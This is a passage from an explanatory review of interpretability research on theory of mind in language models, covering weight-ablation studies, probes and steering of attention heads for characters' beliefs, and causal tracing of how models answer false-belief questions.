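| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8 to 51.7 | 77.8 to 80.0 | 55.2 to 42.3 | 8.30 to 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 to 50.9 | 57.3 to 53.0 | 61.7 to 50.3 | 6.25 to 6.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.9 to 47.9 | 72.5 to 35.0 | 62.3 to 52.2 | 7.22 to 8.37 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7 to 47.8 | 38.8 to 38.8 | 73.3 to 50.8 | 7.14 to 7.70 |
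| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 to 43.4 | 48.8 to 18.8 | 72.9 to 51.7 | 6.85 to 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3 to 38.1 | 14.5 to 33.8 | 46.2 to 39.6 | 7.46 to 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8 to 63.4 | 67.3 to 67.8 | 60.0 to 62.0 | 7.77 to 7.67 |

Jamba is the only one of the 15 models without rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order. Across the other 14, false-belief accuracy fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points and true-belief accuracy by 12.7, each about a fifth of its original value. True-belief accuracy fell by more points than false-belief accuracy in nine of the 14 models.

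A drop on true-belief questions can still reflect damage to theory of mind, because theory of mind includes tracking true beliefs. But in one control, nobody moves anything. A man leaves his keys in a drawer, his wife finds them and leaves them there, and there is no other location in the story. Accuracy on this control fell by 8.4 points on average, almost as much as on false-belief questions. That looks more like a loss of reading comprehension than a loss of the ability to represent someone else's false belief.

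False-belief accuracy rose in some cases. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 87.5% to 96.0% on unexpected-contents stories, but fell from 89.5% to 66.5% when somebody had told the character what was inside. The altered model may simply name what the label says more often. The rise amounts to only three or four of 40 stories, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed in the same way and by much more, from 18.5% to 54.5% on false beliefs and from 77.0% to 40.0% when the character had been told.

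The best evidence for an effect specific to false beliefs comes from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They lost 30 to 38 points on false-belief questions, much more than they lost on the controls. They also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The altered Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 7.46, close to the 7.82 of the much smaller, unaltered Llama-3.2-3B. These two models had similar overall scores on the belief tasks, but the altered 8B model did worse on false-belief questions (26% versus 45%), so general weakness does not explain the whole drop.

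### Copying and exam questions

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word. Most of the altered models did considerably worse, especially on longer passages. They describe this as a loss of "contextual localization", the ability to keep track of where things are in a text. But their score is the share of the original tokens that appear anywhere in the output, so a model that returned every token in the wrong order would get a perfect score. The drop therefore shows that the models reproduced fewer of the tokens, which doesn't establish that they lost track of the order.

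Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell in most models too. The drops were larger in subjects such as moral scenarios, logical fallacies and business ethics than in global facts or high-school mathematics, where some scores rose. Wu and colleagues consider the first group closer to theory of mind. But questions about moral scenarios and fallacies also depend heavily on close reading, and small models often score so low in mathematics that their scores have little room to fall.

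### Choosing the most damaging mask

For each model, Wu and colleagues tried 25 values of $\kappa$, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, and reported the one that most reduced accuracy on the test questions. This exaggerates the effect, because the lowest of 25 scores partly reflects chance. If the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points between independent masks, the lowest of 25 will typically be about 4 points below the mean. The reported drops are between 6 and 23 points in 13 of the 14 models with rotary encoding, so selection cannot account for most of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most damaging mask lowered the average by only 0.1 points. Choosing $\kappa$ on half the tasks and reporting results on the other half would have removed the bias.

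Random masks went through the same range of sizes and had almost no effect at any of them, so choosing the worst would have made little difference. A more serious problem is that random weights are too easy a comparison. By the approximation above, changing one weight raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} F_{jj}\,(\bar{\theta} - \theta_j)^2,$$

where $\bar{\theta}$ is the replacement value. Most weights are already close to the average of their matrix, so replacing them changes little. The selected weights in the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, were much larger than those selected elsewhere. A fairer control would use weights of similar size from the same matrices.

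Wu and colleagues report only the random control. A different control would show whether the selection has anything to do with theory of mind. Researchers could select weights using copying exercises or arithmetic problems, subtract the weights selected for web text in the same way, and test the altered model on false-belief tasks. If the damage were similar, the method would probably be finding weights needed for any task that involves reading a passage.

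### Rotary encoding and the first token

Wu and colleagues explain the damage by its effect on attention. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and compares it with a key vector for each token so far. The larger the dot product of the two vectors, the more information the head takes from that token.

Rotary position encoding makes the match depend on distance. It splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the match between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

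$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \left(q_i^{(m)}\right)^{\top} R\big((j-i)\,\omega_m\big)\, k_j^{(m)}, \qquad \omega_m = b^{-2m/d},$$

where $R$ is a rotation, $d$ is the length of the vectors and $b$ is a constant. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, and later pairs turn more and more slowly. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found that Gemma 7B has its largest queries and keys in the slow pairs. Wu and colleagues found that the selected weights affect mainly the pairs with the largest activations.

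The other part of the explanation is the *attention sink*. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It usually goes to the first token, which contributes very little information. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, sinks limit how much the other tokens mix with each other.

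The proposed chain of events is then:

1. Changing the selected weights alters the largest components of the queries and keys.
2. The first token's key turns away from the queries. At positions where the sink had shifted, the average angle between them grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees.
3. The first token gets less attention, and other tokens get more. One head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.
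4. The model mixes in irrelevant information and misreads the story.

Even a small change in angle can matter. In a rough calculation that uses the average lengths and angles Wu and colleagues report, and assumes 128-dimensional heads and 50 other tokens, the first token's share of attention would fall from about 74% to 48%. About two thirds of the drop comes from the other tokens' keys, which turn by only 1.6 degrees but are more than five times as long as the first token's key.

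The later steps have less support. Wu and colleagues found that over 30% of the sinks in layer 10 shifted, but they counted any change of more than 0.01, such as a drop from 0.70 to 0.68. They did not restore the original attention pattern to see whether the right answers returned, which would have tested whether the shift causes the errors.

It is also doubtful that the damage is to positional information. In layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, the selected weights cluster around pairs 39 and 40 of 64. With Llama 3's $b$ of 500,000, these pairs turn by less than two degrees over 100 tokens, so they carry almost no information about word order in a short story. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) describes how slow pairs can help with position over much longer distances. Wu and colleagues note that rotary encoding changes the angle between the queries and the first key by only 0.11 degrees, while their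 intervention changes it by 2.77 degrees, and conclude that the intervention overwhelms the positional information. The same numbers could mean that the angle held little positional information to begin with. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs mainly carry meaning.

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) support that view in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. They replaced the largest query and key values, which also lie in the slow pairs, with an average value while the model read the prompt. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 4.0% on school mathematics problems, and from 100% to between 0% and 9% on finding a number hidden in filler text. On questions about which country a city is in, which the model can answer from memory, it fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. Replacing other values had almost no effect. Jin and colleagues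 changed activations instead of weights, and far more severely than Wu and colleagues changed weights, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The results still suggest that Wu and colleagues disturbed a part of attention that models need to use almost any information in a prompt.

Jamba's results fit the proposed mechanism, since the model has neither rotary encoding nor these unusually large values, and no value of $\kappa$ lowered its average score. However, Jamba combines attention with another kind of layer, Mamba, which could also explain its lower sensitivity. The lack of rotary encoding alone would not protect a model from losing its attention sinks. When Gu and colleagues trained small transformers with different position encodings, sinks formed in all of them, in 18% of heads with rotary encoding and 20% with no position encoding. Repeating the experiment on an ordinary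 transformer without rotary encoding, such as OPT, would separate the two explanations.

### "A small, specialized set"

The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025. That November, a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, the university of two of the researchers, said that models use "a small, specialized set of internal connections to handle social reasoning" (*Mind Readers*, 2025). Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, likewise called the set "exceptionally small and specialized", but also reported that the damage extended beyond social reasoning.

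Wu and colleagues changed a small number of weights, but "specialized" is not a fair description of the results, because the same changes also impaired copying, exam answers and questions about keys that nobody had moved. Petrova cites the random masks as evidence of a specialized function, but they show only that the selected weights matter more than typical ones. The preprint's abstract gives a more careful description, which includes the damage to language understanding as well as to theory of mind.

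The press release also suggests that the findings could help make models more efficient by activating only the weights responsible for a task. That would require the selected weights to perform most of the task's computation. Wu and colleagues tested the reverse case, altering those weights while keeping the other 99.99% active.

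## Reading and steering beliefs in attention heads

Researchers fit probes to a model's activations to look for a representation of where Nadia thinks her keys are. If a probe succeeds, they can push the activations along the direction it uses and check whether the model's answers change. Switching off units or changing weights can ruin those answers without showing whether the model has such a representation.

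### How a probe reads a head

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) started this line of research in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, using two small chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They probed attention heads one at a time. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, and each outputs 128 numbers at every token.

The stories came from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues added a statement about the milk to each version, ran the model on the text and recorded every head's output at the last token. They gave each text two labels: whether the statement is true according to the protagonist, and whether it is true according to an "oracle", a reader who knows everything.

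| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

For each head and each label, they fitted a probe of the kind described earlier, with 128 weights and a constant. Fitting means choosing the values that minimise

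$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the statement in text $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $p_i$ is the probe's estimate that it is true. Confident mistakes cost the most. For a true statement, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3. The language model itself does not change.

A probe's accuracy is the share of held-out texts for which its estimate falls on the right side of 0.5. Guessing gives 50%. A probe that tracks the facts instead of Noor's belief also scores 50%, because it is right only on the half of the texts in which she saw the swap.

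### Where the informative heads are

The oracle's label could be read from many of Mistral's heads. The best head, in layer 14, reached 97.8% accuracy, and the top ten were all in layers 13 to 15. For the protagonist's label, most heads did no better than guessing. The ten best were all in layer 10 and scored between 76.5% and 78.3%, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. In DeepSeek, too, the oracle's label was easier to read than the protagonist's.

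Because the swap happens in both versions, the oracle's label depends only on which kind of milk the statement names. In many of the other stories, the changed state is also unwelcome to the character, as with eaten mangoes, damaged coral, crushed tomatoes and wilted flowers. A probe could score well by detecting an unwelcome outcome in the statement, without any information about the events. Probing the statements without their stories would show how much of the 97.8% this explains.

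The protagonist's label requires two pieces of information. Let $s$ be 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she misses it, and let $c$ be 1 if the statement names the new milk and −1 if it names the old. Then the statement is true for the oracle when $c = 1$, and true for Noor when

$$s \times c = 1.$$

A linear probe can add $s$ and $c$ but cannot multiply them. If a head's output contained only the two separate values, a linear rule could get at most three of the four rows in the table right, or 75%. Such a rule would be right about every story of one kind and half the stories of the other. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories, so its output probably contains some of the product. That would mean the model has combined what Noor saw with the statement's content. This evidence is only suggestive, because the margin over 75% is small and averaging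 over 100 splits could hide rules that favor one kind of story in some splits and the other kind in others.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted probes that sort texts into all four rows at once. The best scored 79.0%, against 25% for guessing. This is weaker evidence of a combined representation than it seems, because a probe can pick out any single row by adding the two values. For example, only texts in the last row have both "missed the swap" and "names the old milk". Small neural networks used as probes were more accurate still, but they can multiply the two values themselves.

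### A perfect score from "did not see"

Suppose a researcher wants to decode Nadia's belief and follows every story with the same statement, "The keys are in the drawer". In half the stories Nadia saw Tom move the keys, and in the other half she "did not see" him do it. The statement is true for her only in the second half. Let $x$ be 1 if the text contains "did not see" and 0 otherwise. The probe

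$$p = \sigma(10x - 5)$$

gives 0.993 for every story in which she missed the move and 0.007 for every other story. It scores 100% on new stories too, although all it detects is a phrase.

Adding the statement "The keys are in the pocket" to the test set exposes it. The phrase now goes with a true statement half the time and a false one half the time, so accuracy falls to 50%. The BigToM design includes this control. A subtler shortcut could survive it, if the model combines the words "did not see" with the statement mechanically. Stories that separate the phrase from the belief would catch both shortcuts:

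| Change to the story | Is "The keys are in the drawer" true for Nadia? | Phrase detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia did not see Tom water the plants, but she saw him move the keys. | No | True |
| Nadia did not see Tom move the keys, but he phoned to tell her. | No | True |
| Nadia was at work when Tom moved the keys. | Yes | False |

The phrase detector gets all three wrong. A probe that reads Nadia's belief should get them right without refitting.

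Zhu and colleagues have partial evidence of this kind from ToMi, where characters miss events because they have left the room. Heads that did well on BigToM also tended to do well on ToMi (a correlation of 0.86), so their success does not depend on one phrase. But the researchers fitted new probes to the ToMi stories, and their directions were only moderately similar to those from BigToM.

Models can also use the order of events as a shortcut. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used stories in which two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them. The order in which they painted was randomised. Qwen2.5-3B chose the colour the observer had seen in 87% of cases, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the two orders, which means that much of its success came from the order of the sentences.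 Three models with about 7 billion parameters did well in either order.

### Twelve models and two controls

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended the probing to six Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. They used the same stories but probed the residual stream after each layer instead of individual attention heads.

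Accuracy for the oracle's label was close to 100% in the first layers of most models. Even Pythia-70M reached 95%, which fits the suspicion that the label needs little understanding of the story. Accuracy for the protagonist's label started low and rose in the middle layers, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning for chat raised it by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B but made little difference in Llama-2-70B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the low early scores to overfitting. The early layers may also represent what Noor saw and what the statement names separately. A linear probe would then fail because the label depends on the product of the two, which a linear probe can't compute.

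A probe on Llama-2-70B has thousands of parameters and might memorise its training examples. To test for this, Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels and fitted the probes again. Accuracy fell to chance, which they take as evidence that the original probes had found real structure. But shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new stories, so even a probe that memorises would score about 50% on those stories. Hewitt and Liang's original control from 2019 is more demanding because it gives each word an arbitrary label and keeps that label in the test set. A probe that memorises words can therefore score well on the control, which reveals the memorising.

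The second control reduced the activations to their main directions of variation before fitting the probe. With 100 directions, a probe has about 100 values to adjust. The probe usually kept most of its accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the full activations have, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. Neither control tests whether the probe relies on surface cues. The phrase detector above would pass both, because it needs only one dimension and would score 50% on shuffled labels.

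Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the wording:

- Ten random tokens before the statement lowered accuracy for the protagonist's label.
- An additional statement taken from another story lowered it in every model.
- Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story generally lowered it too, although the researchers had expected this to help.
- Telling the model what the character believed at the start raised it.

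Accuracy for the oracle's label stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. The researchers conclude that models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. The last variation is hard to interpret, because a sentence such as "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" gives the probe another phrase to match against the statement.

### Pushing the heads

To test whether the directions affect answers, Zhu and colleagues chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and changed their outputs while the model generated its answer:

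$$z_h \;\rightarrow\; z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h.$$

Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\theta_h$ is the chosen direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's normal activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, so $\alpha = 10$ means a push of ten standard deviations. The table gives percent accuracy on BigToM questions about what the character believes. "Both" counts a scenario only if the model answers both versions correctly.

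| Model | Direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| | Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| | True for the protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| | False for the oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| | True for the protagonist and false for the oracle | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| | Random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| | True for the protagonist | 73 | 50 | 42 |
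| | False for the oracle | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| | True for the protagonist and false for the oracle | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering along the direction that best reads the character's belief had almost no effect on Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger representation of the facts overwhelms it. Steering along the combined direction, which comes from the four-way probe, doubled Mistral's false-belief score. This direction corresponds to the last row of the first table, so pushing along it may make the model treat every character as having missed the event. That would raise false-belief scores and lower true-belief scores, as happened in both models. For DeepSeek, the share of scenarios with both answers right hardly changed, and steering in a random direction did slightly better. Mistral's false-belief score rose much more than its true-belief score fell, and part of that fall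 came from answers that the scoring program could not interpret.

Some of Mistral's gain has little to do with beliefs. Steering corrected 33 of 100 false-belief answers, but at least three of those 33 had originally described the right belief and begun with the wrong letter. One began with the letter for crushed tomatoes, then described the character as believing the tomatoes were "ripe and perfect".

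The combined direction also improved performance on tasks other than the one it came from. On questions about what the character would do, it raised the share of scenarios with both answers right from 26% to 33% in Mistral and from 31% to 37% in DeepSeek. Mistral's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while its score on the MMLU exam changed by no more than 0.2 points. Steering evidently does not disrupt the model's general performance, but MMLU does not test whether it also affects the tracking of outdated photographs or moved objects.

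### Pushing the residual stream

Bortoletto and colleagues compared this method with contrastive activation addition, which needs no probe. For each layer, it averages the difference between the activations for a right and a wrong completion of the same story:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[a_l(p, c^+) - a_l(p, c^-)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of examples, $p$ is the story, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the right and wrong completions. The researchers then add a multiple of $v_l$ to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. The table shows the share of scenarios, in percent, for which each model got both belief questions right.

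| Model | Unsteered | Heads steered | Residual stream steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 44 | 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 | 35 | 66 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 | 59 | 91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 | 78 | 95 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 | 59 | 89 |

The same vectors raised Llama-2-13B-chat's score from 31% to 87% on the hardest task, inferring a character's belief from an action. The gains in the 13B and 70B models are large, but those in the 7B models may mean little. Without steering, Llama-2-7B scored 44% on true beliefs, 44% on false beliefs and 44% on both together, while its chat version scored 56%, 56% and 55%. We would expect these scores if one model nearly always chose the first option and the other the second, regardless of what the character believed, and the right answer was in the same position in both versions of a story.

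The vector may also capture more than another person's perspective. It is the difference between right and wrong completions, so it could make right answers more likely in general. Bortoletto and colleagues tested the models on stories in which an irrelevant event replaced the swap, such as a musician starting to play while Noor works. Steering improved every model's score on these stories. They take this as evidence that steering does no harm, but it also suggests that some of the benefit is unrelated to false beliefs.

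### Training the early layers

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, used a different kind of probe to choose where to intervene. They ran the text of a negotiation or an attempt at persuasion through one copy of a model, either Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. They then inserted the activations from one layer into a second copy of the same model, which answered questions about what each speaker believed, wanted and intended. They repeated this for different layers to look for those whose activations produced the best answers.

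Activations from early layers usually gave the highest accuracy. For one negotiator's desires, Llama's accuracy was 40.8% with activations from layer 2 and 2.4% with activations from layer 24, against a baseline of 39.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that models encode theory of mind mainly in their early layers. A simpler explanation is that early activations still closely resemble the words of the conversation, and the second copy can work out the desires itself because it is a complete language model, about as powerful as a probe can be. The low score for layer 24 may mean only that the second copy could not interpret activations in that form. Tests with separate linear classifiers also showed the most usable information in early layers, but negotiators often mention what they need, so the words alone may be enough to identify their desires.

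In the next step, which Li and colleagues call steering, they train small additional sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, rather than adding a fixed direction. They train these adapters in the layers up to the chosen one to make the second copy answer the questions correctly. Accuracy rose from 2.4% to 51.5% for the negotiator's desires at layer 24, and from 51.0% to 99.2% for the persuader's desires at layer 2 in the persuasion dialogues.

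The models' replies in conversation improved as well. Human judges rated from 0 to 1 how well replies to 100 negotiations reflected the other speaker's state of mind. Llama's average rose from 0.165 to 0.485, and Qwen's from 0.140 to 0.565. Under the scoring guide, replies with explicit phrases such as "You believe that..." earned top marks and those without psychological wording earned none, so a change of style could account for part of the increase. Coherence and negotiating strategy also improved, but by less.

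A version with adapters in the early layers of the first copy and every layer of the second scored only 0.310 with Llama. Li and colleagues argue that this supports the view that social reasoning is a localized function. A better test would train the same number of later layers, because adapting fewer layers can work better for reasons unrelated to their location.

### Present, used, located

Probing supports the conclusion that attention heads contain information about beliefs. The support is moderate for the protagonist's beliefs, because probes are around 80% accurate in the better models on stories with a fixed structure, and less accurate when the wording changes.

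A probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses the information. Mistral answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly, while a probe on one of its heads correctly classified 76% of the statements in false-belief stories. If the probe does read Noor's belief, the model often fails to use it when answering. Tracing experiments have also found information that is readable at a token but not used there in the expected way. Steering shows that a direction can affect the answer, but a large push may take the activations outside their normal range, as may setting a unit to zero. Erasing the direction, or replacing its value with the value from the other version of the same story, would be more informative.

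Showing that the capability is located in particular heads requires still more evidence. Steering a head can take effect in any later layer, and research on editing stored facts has found that a successful edit need not reveal where a fact is located. The Llama-2 results illustrate the problem, since steering the heads whose probes performed best helped much less than steering whole layers without selecting heads.

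Steele and colleagues found a small subspace that holds the colour a character attributes to a cup. Copying its contents from another story changes the model's answer about the character's belief, but it changes answers about the cup's real colour almost as strongly (89–95%). The successful intervention therefore does not show that this subspace is where the model represents beliefs. The model separates belief from reality at the question, where other subspaces select which of the two colours to report. The probes used by Bortoletto and colleagues cannot distinguish the subspace that holds the colour from those that select which colour to report.

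### When an internal state counts as a belief

Even a state that a model uses might be too narrow or too unstable to count as a "belief". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to some degree. They intended these for a model's own beliefs about the world, such as whether Paris is in France. The oracle's label is close to this kind of belief. But a model can represent that Noor expects oat milk without treating that expectation as true, so the criteria need some adapting for her belief.

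*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. The oracle probes meet this criterion easily, and the protagonist probes meet it less well. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against relying on accuracy alone, because many other properties can coincide with truth in a dataset. Their earlier work tested probes that had told true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%.

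*Coherence* requires decoded beliefs to be logically consistent and to stay the same when the text is rephrased. If a probe decodes the belief that Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer, it should also decode that she thinks they are not in the pocket. The drop in accuracy after ten random tokens is evidence against the coherence of the protagonist probes, since those tokens don't change what the character believes.

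*Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method work across subjects. The transfer from BigToM to ToMi is encouraging, but both datasets consist mainly of stories in which somebody misses a change. A stricter test would include characters who are misinformed, forget something or draw a wrong conclusion from what they saw.

*Use* means that the state affects the model's answers as a belief should. Changing Noor's represented belief should change both what the model says she thinks and what it predicts she will do, but not its answers about the actual milk. Steering partly meets the first requirement, since the combined direction affected answers about both beliefs and actions. But that direction also pushes against the oracle's view, so it may change the model's answers about the facts as well.

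Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to probes for whether a statement is true. The probes were highly accurate in large models and moderately coherent, and steering had reliable effects. The probes were also uniform when trained on varied data, and results were especially encouraging for single heads. These probes concern what the model itself treats as true. A model could represent that well without tracking what anyone else believes.

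## Tracing how a model answers a false-belief question

Ablation and steering can show that part of a model affects its answers about beliefs, but not what steps lead to those answers. To trace the steps, researchers propose an algorithm the model might use, then replace part of the model's internal state and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The two most detailed studies of this kind trace how a model answers a question about a belief and how it distinguishes that belief from the facts.

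### Predicting the answer after a swap

An interchange intervention needs two texts. This pair follows a design by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*:

- **Original:** Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains? (Coffee.)
- **Donor:** Carla fills a cup with tea. Then Bob fills a bottle with water. What does Carla believe the cup contains? (Tea.)

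Researchers copy the vector at one token and one layer from the donor run into a run on the original prompt. The later layers then run as usual.

Suppose the researchers replace the vector at the last token before the answer. The new answer depends on what information that vector holds at the chosen layer:

| Information in the donor's vector | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the answer yet | Coffee |
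| The names "Carla" and "cup" | Coffee |
| "Fetch the first drink in the story" | Beer |
| The word "tea" | Tea |

Beer is not the correct answer to either text. If the model outputs "beer" after the swap, it cannot have copied the donor's answer or looked up Carla's cup by name. The donor's vector must have redirected the model's subsequent search of the original story.

The hypothesized algorithm is known as a causal model, and each of its variables is matched with part of the network's activations. Let $A$ be a variable and $F$ the matching activations. The hypothesis predicts that

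$$\text{network}\big(\text{original};\, F \leftarrow F_{\text{donor}}\big) = \text{algorithm}\big(\text{original};\, A \leftarrow A_{\text{donor}}\big).$$

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of text pairs for which the algorithm and the network agree. If they agree for every variable, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network: it correctly describes the network's behaviour at a coarser level, even under interventions.

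### How the model finds the drink

Prakash and colleagues applied this method mainly to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In their account, the model gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance, and uses these labels rather than names to find Carla's drink.

The basic operation is a *lookback*. The model puts one copy of a label (the *address*) next to some information at an earlier token, and another copy (the *pointer*) at a later token. The pointer shapes an attention head's query and the address shapes the key, so a good match directs the head's attention to the earlier token. The pointer and the address need not be identical, because the head transforms both before comparing them. The head then copies the information stored beside the address, called the *payload*. This arrangement suits a model that processes the story before the question,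 because it can store labels beside the drinks and use the question to select which drink to retrieve.

For the original story, the steps are:

1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for Bob and the bottle carry the labels "first character" and "first object". Those for Carla and the cup carry "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33–38, the token "coffee" holds copies of Carla's and the cup's labels, together with its own label, "second drink". The token "beer" holds the corresponding first labels.
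3. By layer 34, the labels of the character and the object in the question have reached the final token, where they form a pointer.
4. In the *binding lookback*, this pointer matches the address at "coffee". The head brings back only the label "second drink", which the final token holds in layers 34–52.
5. In the *answer lookback*, between layers 52 and 56, the label "second drink" serves as a new pointer. It leads back to the same token, and this time the head fetches the word "coffee".

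The model thus reads from the same token twice, once for a label and once for a word. The swap described above supports this. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the final token's vector in any layer from 34 to 52, the answer consistently changed from "coffee" to "beer". When they replaced it after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs they tested.

Another experiment tested step 2 with a donor story that contained the original's two sentences in reverse order. Carla's cup held coffee in both stories, so the answer to both was "coffee". Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's vectors at the same words. This swapped the drinks' order labels but left the words unchanged. In layers 33–38, the swap changed the answer to "beer". In earlier layers it did not, as one would expect if the labels had not yet reached the drinks.

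The algorithm also predicts that some swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Exchanging the labels at the characters' and containers' own tokens should change both the address and the pointer, so that they still match. When Prakash and colleagues made this swap, the answer stayed the same, as predicted. When they held the drink tokens at their original values, so that only the pointer could change, the same swap in layers 20–34 switched the answer to the other drink.

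These results need to be taken together because the original story contains only two drinks, so any disturbance that stopped the model from answering "coffee" might produce "beer". But general disruption poorly explains a change in the answer that appears in the predicted layers and disappears when the pointer and address change together.

### When one character can see the other

In the stories so far, neither character knows what the other is doing. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container, so "unknown" is the right answer when the question is what Bob believes the cup contains. Other versions of the story add "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which changes the right answer to "coffee".

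Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a *visibility lookback* here. It creates a label for the relation between the two characters and places one copy at the sentence about who can see whom and another at the question. Matching the copies lets the model use information about Carla when it processes the question about Bob.

They tested this with a donor story in which the character could see the other's actions, and looked for a change from "unknown" to the drink:

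| Vectors replaced | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Those in the visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| Those in the question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Neither of the single replacements worked in layers 24–31. Prakash and colleagues infer that these layers contain separate copies of the pointer and the address, so replacing only one creates a mismatch. Both replacements could also fail if several heads move the information gradually, in different layers, because replacing the vectors at only one end partway through the transfer would change only part of the information. Replacing the vectors at both ends works under either explanation.

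The content of the payload is also uncertain. When Prakash and colleagues blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier parts of the text, the intervention became less effective, even after the layers in which character labels form. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's order label.

### How far the account extends

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly. A perfect score on 80 pairs makes a failure rate above about 4% unlikely, but only for stories of the same kind. The stories came from four templates, filled in with 103 names, 21 containers and 23 drinks or other contents. The prompt also stated the rule that a character must perform or observe an action to form a belief about it, so the experiments don't show whether the model would have used the same steps without being given a rule.

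These characters are also never mistaken the way Nadia is. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, and nobody changes the contents without his knowledge. The experiments therefore trace how a model distinguishes knowledge from ignorance, which is only part of what a false-belief question requires. They trace even that part incompletely, because the published pseudocode for the algorithm has no branch that outputs "unknown".

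BigToM provides some evidence about outdated beliefs. In one experiment, the original was the story about oat milk and almond milk, where the right answer was "almond milk". The donor was an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first of its two states. Replacing the final token's vector in layers 33–51 with the donor's changed the answer to "oat milk", the first state in the original. The swap evidently transferred an order label from one story to the other. Prakash and colleagues call these results preliminary because they could not repeat all their experiments on BigToM. They also found that the subspaces differed from those in the restaurant stories, even where the information appeared to play the same role.

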